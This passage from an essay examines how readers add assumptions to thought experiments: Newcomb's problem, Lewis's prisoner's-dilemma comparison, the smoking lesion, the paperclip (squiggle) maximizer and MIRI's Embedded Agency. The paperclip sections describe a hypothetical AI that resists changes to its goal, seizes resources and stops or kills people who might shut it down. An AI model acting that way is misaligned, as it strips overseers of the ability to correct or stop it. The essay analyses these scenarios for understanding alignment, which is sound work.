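| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential decision theorists therefore recommend one box as soon as the predictor does very slightly better than a coin.

Under *causal decision theory*, people should choose an action by what it will cause. The player's choice can't change whether the million is already in the box. If he thinks it is there with probability *q*, one box is worth $1,000,000*q* to him and both boxes are worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*, just as Bill does better by 1 if he keeps his cap, whatever Rose does. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's book *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between this kind of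 dominance reasoning and Richard Jeffrey's theory, which uses conditional expected values.

### How good the predictor has to be

Nozick made his predictor almost infallible. As far as the player knows, it has never been wrong about him, and it has often been right about people like him. Most people who retell the problem keep this accuracy, but the disagreement between the two theories doesn't depend on it. A reader who thinks it does has picked up an extra assumption from the story.

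In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis called the predictor's extreme reliability "inessential" to the disagreement. He averaged the player's confidence that the predictor is right if the player takes the thousand and the player's confidence that it is right if the player leaves it. The theories disagree when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005.

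The average accuracy can be high enough to favor taking one box even when the predictor does badly with one group of players. Suppose it correctly spots 90% of those who take both boxes but only 20% of those who take one, for an average of 55%. A player who takes one box can then expect $200,000, and one who takes both can expect $1,000 + $100,000 = $101,000.

Whether causal and evidential decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem depends on the amounts of money as well as the predictor's accuracy. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick pointed out that people's choices may change if the amount in the transparent box does. With $900,000 there and the usual $1,000,000 in the opaque box, the theories disagree only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.95. With $1 in the transparent box, the threshold is 0.5000005. The familiar amounts also put the threshold close to one half, so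 the predictor in the usual story is far more accurate than the disagreement requires.

In Newcomb's problem, a nearly infallible predictor makes readers wonder about free will, time travel and whether the player could trick it. A friend who knows the player well and guesses right 60% of the time raises none of these questions, and evidential and causal decision theory still disagree about what to do. A very accurate predictor is still useful for teaching because it makes the case for taking one box hard to dismiss. At 99% accuracy, most people who take one box win $1 million. At 51%, people who take one box average $510,000 and people who take both average $491,000, a difference few would feel strongly about.

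### Objections to the boxes

Some readers refuse to answer Newcomb's problem, and Lewis reports their complaint that nobody should rely on intuitions about "goofball cases" so unlike real-life decisions. The problem still arises when the predictor is right only 51% of the time, and such a predictor is not strange, which partly answers the complaint. Lewis replied that people constantly face Newcomb's problem in the form of the prisoner's dilemma.

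Other objections are about the reasoning. Scientific American (1974) reported on letters from readers, many of whom argued that the dominance argument is valid only if the player's choice has no statistical connection with what is in the box. In Newcomb's problem there is such a connection, because the million is much more likely to be there if the player takes one box. Causal theorists accept this but deny that it matters, since the connection gives the player no influence over what is in the box. The magazine also asked what a player should do if people on the other side of the box can see whether it is full. Whether it is full or empty, they know that the player would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

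Readers can also bring assumptions about money to the story that have nothing to do with prediction. A generous player might leave the $1,000 for someone else to find, and so take one box for a reason unrelated to either theory. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the transparent box burns up if the player leaves it behind. The predictor, Omega, also adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses, so that the prize takes nothing from anybody else, and it never plays with the same person twice. These additions make the story sillier, but they bring readers' choices closer to the formal structure.

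The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* points out that the problem isn't a game in the game theorist's sense, because the predictor has no preferences about the outcome. Many readers probably assume that the predictor wants to save its money or reward modesty, just as they may assume that the prosecutor in the prisoner's dilemma wants confessions.

Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 31.4% favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one, and nearly half chose neither. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% one. More philosophers now seem willing to answer, though the two surveys did not reach the same people. The surveys don't show whether respondents had a near-perfect predictor in mind, and some might answer differently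 if told the predictor was 51% accurate.

The two camps also describe the choice differently. Lewis writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that people who take one box see a choice between a million and a thousand, while people who take both think they have no choice about the million. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who expects to take both boxes can't name a sensible aim that this serves. The only candidate is to get more than they would have got by taking one box, and the article rejects that as a justification. Lewis would reply that a rational person should aim for exactly that.

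### Two prisoners as two predictors

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He changed the prisoners' story to make the two easier to compare. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves his thousand.

| | Column leaves the thousand | Column takes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Row leaves the thousand** | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 | 0, 1,001,000 |
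| **Row takes it** | 1,001,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Row is in this position:

1. He can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.
3. He gets the million if, and only if, Column leaves his thousand.

"Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" (Lewis, 1979) describes the two puzzles in nearly the same terms. In both, a player can take or leave a thousand dollars, and he may also get a million, though his choice has no causal effect on whether he does. In the prisoner's dilemma he gets the million if and only if the other player leaves his own thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem he gets it if and only if the predictor predicts that he will leave his thousand.

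Lewis then removes the parts of the predictor's story that the problem doesn't need. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to believe the prediction, or even think of it as one. A machine could put the money in the box whenever a process gave a certain result, provided that someone could have used the process to predict the choice.

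The best predictive process is simulation, putting a replica of the player in a replica of his situation and seeing what the replica does. Lewis allows for replicas made of flesh, of beads on an abacus, or of bits in a computer. The replica can be imperfect, because the predictor only has to be right with a probability above 0.5005. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, and each prisoner has one in the other cell. If Column is Row's replica, the statement about the predictor becomes the statement about Column.

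Lewis's matrix is the trade of caps with larger numbers. Each player has something worth 1,000 to himself and can cause the other to have something worth 1,000,000. In the original trade, Bill's cap is worth 1 to him and Rose's is worth 2, so *r* is one half. If Bill thinks that Rose will choose as he does with probability *p*, giving is worth 2*p* and keeping is worth 1 + 2(1 − *p*), so giving has the higher conditional value only when *p* is above the threshold of 0.75. Lewis's numbers lower the threshold to 0.5005, so two strangers might easily be alike enough for giving to have the higher conditional value in his version but not in the original trade.

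Lewis called his matrix "a perfectly typical case" of the prisoner's dilemma, but in some prisoner's dilemmas the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. In Lewis's matrix, taking the thousand is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, which allow two players to do better by tossing coins than by both cooperating, defecting gains a player 7 if the other cooperates and only 1 if the other defects. Dominance still conflicts with conditional expected value in such a game when the players are alike enough, but the game doesn't fit the usual boxes, because the transparent box would have to be worth 7 in one case and 1 in the other.

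People who accept Lewis's comparison still disagree about what to do. Lewis took both boxes, and would have betrayed his partner however alike they were, because the partner's choice doesn't depend on his. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had resisted the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe whose two halves match exactly, with his double in the other half. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double is certain to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He granted that it isn't true causation, but thought it was just as good for making sure things get done.

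*Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (Woodward 2006) rejects the comparison, including, in its subtitle, the idea that the dilemma is even "Two Newcomb Problems Side by Side". José Luis Bermúdez has also objected that a prisoner who is sure his partner will match him can no longer take seriously the outcomes in which they differ, so from his own point of view he doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good objection to a story about perfect twins, but it has much less force against Lewis, whose argument only requires a prisoner to think a match is slightly more likely than not.

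Lewis doesn't establish how often real partners pass even that low threshold. Row usually knows a lot about himself before he decides. If he already knows that he is cautious and distrusts accomplices, he may learn little more from his final choice about what Column will do. Philosophers have argued about this mainly through a story about cigarettes.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a brain lesion makes people likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Somebody who would enjoy smoking and knows all this has to decide whether to smoke. Causal decision theorists recommend smoking, because abstaining has no effect on the lesion. Critics of evidential decision theory usually object that it recommends abstaining, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

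As in Newcomb's problem, a hidden fact affects both the choice and the outcome, and the choice doesn't affect the hidden fact. The blog post *Cigarettes, hard labour and a box full of money* presents this "Smoker's Dilemma" as a statistical version of Newcomb's problem, and treats both, along with the prisoner's dilemma, as the same underlying problem.

Readers of the story have to set aside the well-known fact that smoking causes cancer, which would give them a good reason to abstain. They have to reason within a discredited hypothesis, since the statistician Ronald Fisher wrongly suggested in the 1950s that a shared genetic cause might explain why smokers get cancer. They also have to remember that smoking is harmless in the story, as people solving the monster puzzles had to remember rules about globes. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial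 intelligence, discussed a version of the problem that replaced cigarettes and cancer with chewing gum and throat abscesses, a link that few people have an opinion about.

The word "smoke" also suggests addiction. If the lesion forces people to smoke, they have no decision to make. If it only gives them a craving, they can notice the craving, which is the starting point of the *tickle defence*. Ellery Eells developed the best-known version in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982).

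Suppose half of 200 people have the lesion, which always causes cancer, and nobody else gets cancer. The lesion affects smoking only by making people more likely to feel a craving, the "tickle".

| | Smoke | Have the lesion | Abstain | Have the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with the craving | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 100 people without it | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

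Overall, smokers are much more likely than abstainers to have the lesion. Suppose smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. If a person ignores his craving, his expected value is 1 − 7.4 = −6.4 for smoking and −2.6 for abstaining, so it seems he should abstain according to evidential theory. But a person who has noticed the craving belongs in the top row, where smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. His expected value is 1 − 9 = −8 for smoking and −9 for abstaining, so he should smoke. For a person without the craving who would enjoy smoking as much, the expected values are 0 and −1. Once people take account of what they know about themselves, evidential and causal theorists give the same advice.

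The defence depends on people knowing their own cravings. Lewis objected that a decision theory should also cover people who don't know their desires perfectly. The lesion might also work in a way nobody feels, for example by tipping the decision at the last moment. The smokers in the top row would then have the lesion more often than the abstainers, and choosing to smoke would be bad news again.

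Evidential theorists disagree about how far the defence goes. Eells thought that an ideal deliberator would know enough about himself for similar reasoning to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Others accept the defence for smoking but still take one box, because they think the predictor's accuracy isn't explained by anything the player can notice in himself. The smoker story is a weaker refutation than the people who use it suppose, because it doesn't specify what the smoker feels. Readers fill in that detail differently and then disagree about what the theory recommends.

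### Paperclips in 2003

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a *superintelligence*, an intellect far better than the best human minds in almost every field, might have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he described a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. It then turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

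Yudkowsky also has a claim to the paperclip example. He mentioned paperclips in a March 2003 email to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, so the dates don't settle who thought of the example first. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other subjects but gives no source for the paperclips. In 2018 Yudkowsky said the idea was his "as far as I know", but that it could still be Bostrom's.

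*Paperclip maximizer*, an entry Yudkowsky helped write for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, defines an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More precisely, the agent values each paperclip by how long it lasts, so one that lasts ten years counts as much as ten that last a year each.

Several of the agent's behaviors can be deduced without any story. The agent won't willingly change its goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. If it expects a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a hundred from switching to staples, it will keep the goal. It will also try to get matter, energy and scientific knowledge, and to stop people from turning it off, because all of these lead to more paperclips. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, since agents with very different goals would have reason to do the same things.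 The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky defends the orthogonality thesis with a second story in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Omega offers human civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would find clever ways to make paperclips, and would keep growing food and doing research so that they could continue. Yudkowsky claims that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective.

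### The lesson readers drew

Readers started adding assumptions early. In 2004 Keith Henson suggested on another mailing list that a paperclip-making AI might think about what paper clips are for, switch to plastic or to report covers, and finally make magnetic disks or tape instead of things that hold papers together. Yudkowsky (2004) replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson had reasoned from what people use paper clips for, but the agent's goal concerns only their number.

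The most common addition to the paperclip maximizer story explains where the AI's goal came from. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* describes a version in which John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. Mary drains his bank account, builds factories, kills everybody who might turn her off, and converts the world into paperclips. The moral seems to be that John should have worded his request more carefully.

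Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that people had distorted his example into one about an AI running a paperclip factory. He thought that nobody at Google would be stupid enough to tell a powerful AI to make paperclips, and that screenwriters use such plots because they need somebody to be stupid to create conflict. He worried instead that people don't know how to give an AI any particular goal and make it keep that goal. They would aim for a sensible goal and get a nearly random one, which the AI might best fulfil by making tiny molecular shapes like paperclips.

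Researchers now call these two failures *outer* and *inner* misalignment. In outer misalignment, people specify the wrong goal. In inner misalignment, they specify or train towards one goal and the AI ends up with another.

| Version | How the AI gets its goal |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, first passage (2003) | He doesn't explain |
| Bostrom, second passage (2003) | Programmers make a mistake in designing its goals |
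| Common retelling | Somebody asks for paperclips and the AI obeys literally |
| Yudkowsky (2018) | Its makers aim at another goal and fail to instil it |

The definition of a paperclip maximizer covers only what the agent does once it has the goal, so it fits every row. Both lessons, including the one Yudkowsky intended, add assumptions to it. People who took the example to be about a design mistake may have learned it correctly from Bostrom. The charge of distortion applies better to the factory and the literal order, though Bostrom's picture of space filled with paperclip factories may have helped suggest them.

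Most of the evidence for the intended lesson also dates from after the example. In his 2003 email, Yudkowsky mentions an intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips but doesn't explain how it came to be so devoted, and the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment came into use around 2019. He may well have meant in 2003 what he said in 2018, but a reader in 2003 could not have known this from the email alone.

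O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* cites the novelist Charles Stross, who thinks people already live among paperclip maximizers because businesses maximize their stock prices regardless of the harm to people or the environment. His comparison keeps the single-minded goal but leaves out superintelligence, which was the reason Bostrom gave for worrying.

It is unknown how many readers misunderstood the paperclip example. In the LessWrong post *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a member responds to tweets from October 2022 in which Yudkowsky called the usual reading a misunderstanding. The member had met the idea in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in Rob Miles's videos about an AI that collects stamps, and on the website Wait But Why, and couldn't see what was wrong with it. This member follows such discussions, so casual readers probably hadn't heard of the intended lesson either.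 One person replying asked why Yudkowsky had waited about a decade to complain. Hardin similarly took thirty years to specify that he meant an "unmanaged" commons, and by then most of his readers had learned the original version.

### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong eventually renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. A historical note in the entry explains that many people had read the example as a failure to give the AI the correct goal. A squiggle is a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. Nobody would order an AI to make squiggles, so the new name doesn't suggest that the AI is following someone's order.

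The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that the entry's account of the idea's origin changed along with its name. The entry used to credit Bostrom with the first description. An editor changed the credit to conversations around 2003 between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and a later edit changed it to an email by Yudkowsky. The note at first stated the intended lesson as a fact, but the later edit attributed that statement to Yudkowsky, which is more accurate.

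The editors did not rewrite the rest of the entry to match the new name. It begins with an agent that collects molecular squiggles, but a few sentences later the agent is accumulating paperclips and building the factories Bostrom described. LessWrong also keeps a separate entry under the old name, last updated in October 2025.

Writers on the site mostly ignored the change. Of the posts members have filed under the renamed entry, five written after its last edit in April 2023 have "paperclip" in their titles, and none has "squiggle". One is "Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation" from July 2025. The sample is small, and a writer who wants readers would naturally choose the word they know, which is one reason famous labels are hard to change. "Stable matching" replaced "stable marriage" on Wikipedia more easily, perhaps because many people already used both names.

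### Emmy and Alexei

*Embedded Agency*, a series of hand-drawn posts that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published in 2018, has characters but no single puzzle. One character, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game on a screen and acts on it through buttons, so he can treat himself and the game as separate things. Another, Emmy, is part of the real world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials.

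Alexei stands for the usual mathematical models of an agent, such as AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back. Emmy stands for any real agent, human or artificial. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four areas:

- how she should choose when she is part of the world she is choosing about;
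- how she can model a world that is bigger than she is;
- how she can trust a more capable successor, or a machine she builds, to pursue her goals;
- how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

The stories introduce problems that can be stated exactly. In one, an agent that knows its own program can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs about what will follow from each choice and takes the option with the best proven result. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would get it $5 and taking the $10 would get it nothing, it takes the $5. It never takes the $10, so the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true by the ordinary rules of logic, which count any "if" statement as true when its first part is false. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that some agents of this kind would find such a proof.

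The same part of the work includes Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. These would be strange cases for Alexei, whose game contains no copy of him, but they are ordinary for Emmy, whose world may also contain other things that run the same program as she does. The drawings are therefore a reply to the complaint about "goofball cases" in much the same way as Lewis's computer replicas.

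Demski and Garrabrant also published a longer text version as a paper in 2019. Both versions have the same characters and cover the same four areas, so comparing them can't show what the story adds, unlike comparing the two papers on Byzantine agreement. The drawn version is quicker to read, and the text version includes more of the argument. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand one version better than the other. Freeling and colleagues got mixed results with easier abstracts, which is a reason not to guess which version is easier to understand.

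In the last post of the series, the two men said they wanted to present the problems as intellectual puzzles, and did not want readers to match each one with a particular way an AI might fail. They were not predicting, for example, that future AI systems would reason by searching for proofs. They thought that the basic concepts people use to describe agents are wrong for agents inside the world, and that people who build powerful AI will need better ones. This is an unusually direct attempt to stop readers from adding an assumption, though the last post probably had the fewest readers.

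In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, "embedded agency" became a standard name for the whole group of problems. LessWrong members voted the first post among the best of 2018. In 2020, Garrabrant published *Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical account of the different ways to divide the same world into an agent and its environment.

Outside it, there is less evidence of influence, and the related work is harder to credit to Emmy. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already published "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" in 2012, about an agent whose environment computes it, without using characters. In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, many of them at Google, proposed a theory of embedded agency for systems in which several learning agents predict one another and themselves. Hutter was part of the group, and the theory builds on his AIXI,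 so they could have arrived at the subject without the drawings. The word "embedded" also had an older use. Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning in Embedded Systems* (1993) is about programs that learn while acting in an environment, and a robotics researcher may take "embedded agent" in that sense.

### Arguments over vivid names

Paperclips are a useful example partly because they are dull. According to LessWrong's entry, they have little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so readers don't get distracted by whether the goal is a good one. Yudkowsky also wanted something worthless even to someone with a very broad idea of what might be valuable, and he remarked that a paperclip seems pointless however long anyone stares at it.

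The example's dullness also makes it easy to dismiss. One person who replied to the puzzled LessWrong member argued that nobody will train an AI to maximize paperclips. People who notice this may conclude that AI isn't dangerous, though they have only found a fault in the example. Another person thought a paperclip story was useful for teaching how precisely people would have to state a goal to an AI that did exactly what they asked. Yudkowsky called that lesson a misunderstanding, so the two sides disagree partly about what the name is for.

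Yudkowsky also objects to choosing among stories at all. He says that people who admire intelligence can't believe a brilliant machine would make paperclips, while people who think of machines as lifeless can believe that but can't believe the machine would be powerful. He wants both groups to ask what such systems would actually do, regardless of which story feels right to them. But he answers them with the story about Omega's offer, and it's hard to see how he could have answered them without a story.

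A name with no story in it avoids these arguments. "Newcomb's problem" contains only a physicist's surname, which can't suggest anything false about prediction, and the problem still became famous because the boxes and the predictor attracted attention. "Smoking lesion" is a much worse name because it links smoking with disease. A teacher could use chewing gum in the example instead, and the only drawback would be that students would have more trouble finding the older literature.

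Gick and Holyoak's experiments suggest another remedy, which is to keep the famous name and add a second story. A teacher could tell students about John's careless order, then about engineers who train an AI to be helpful and end up with one that wants squiggles, and ask what the two stories have in common. Students who compared them would be more likely to see that the danger doesn't depend on anyone asking for paperclips.
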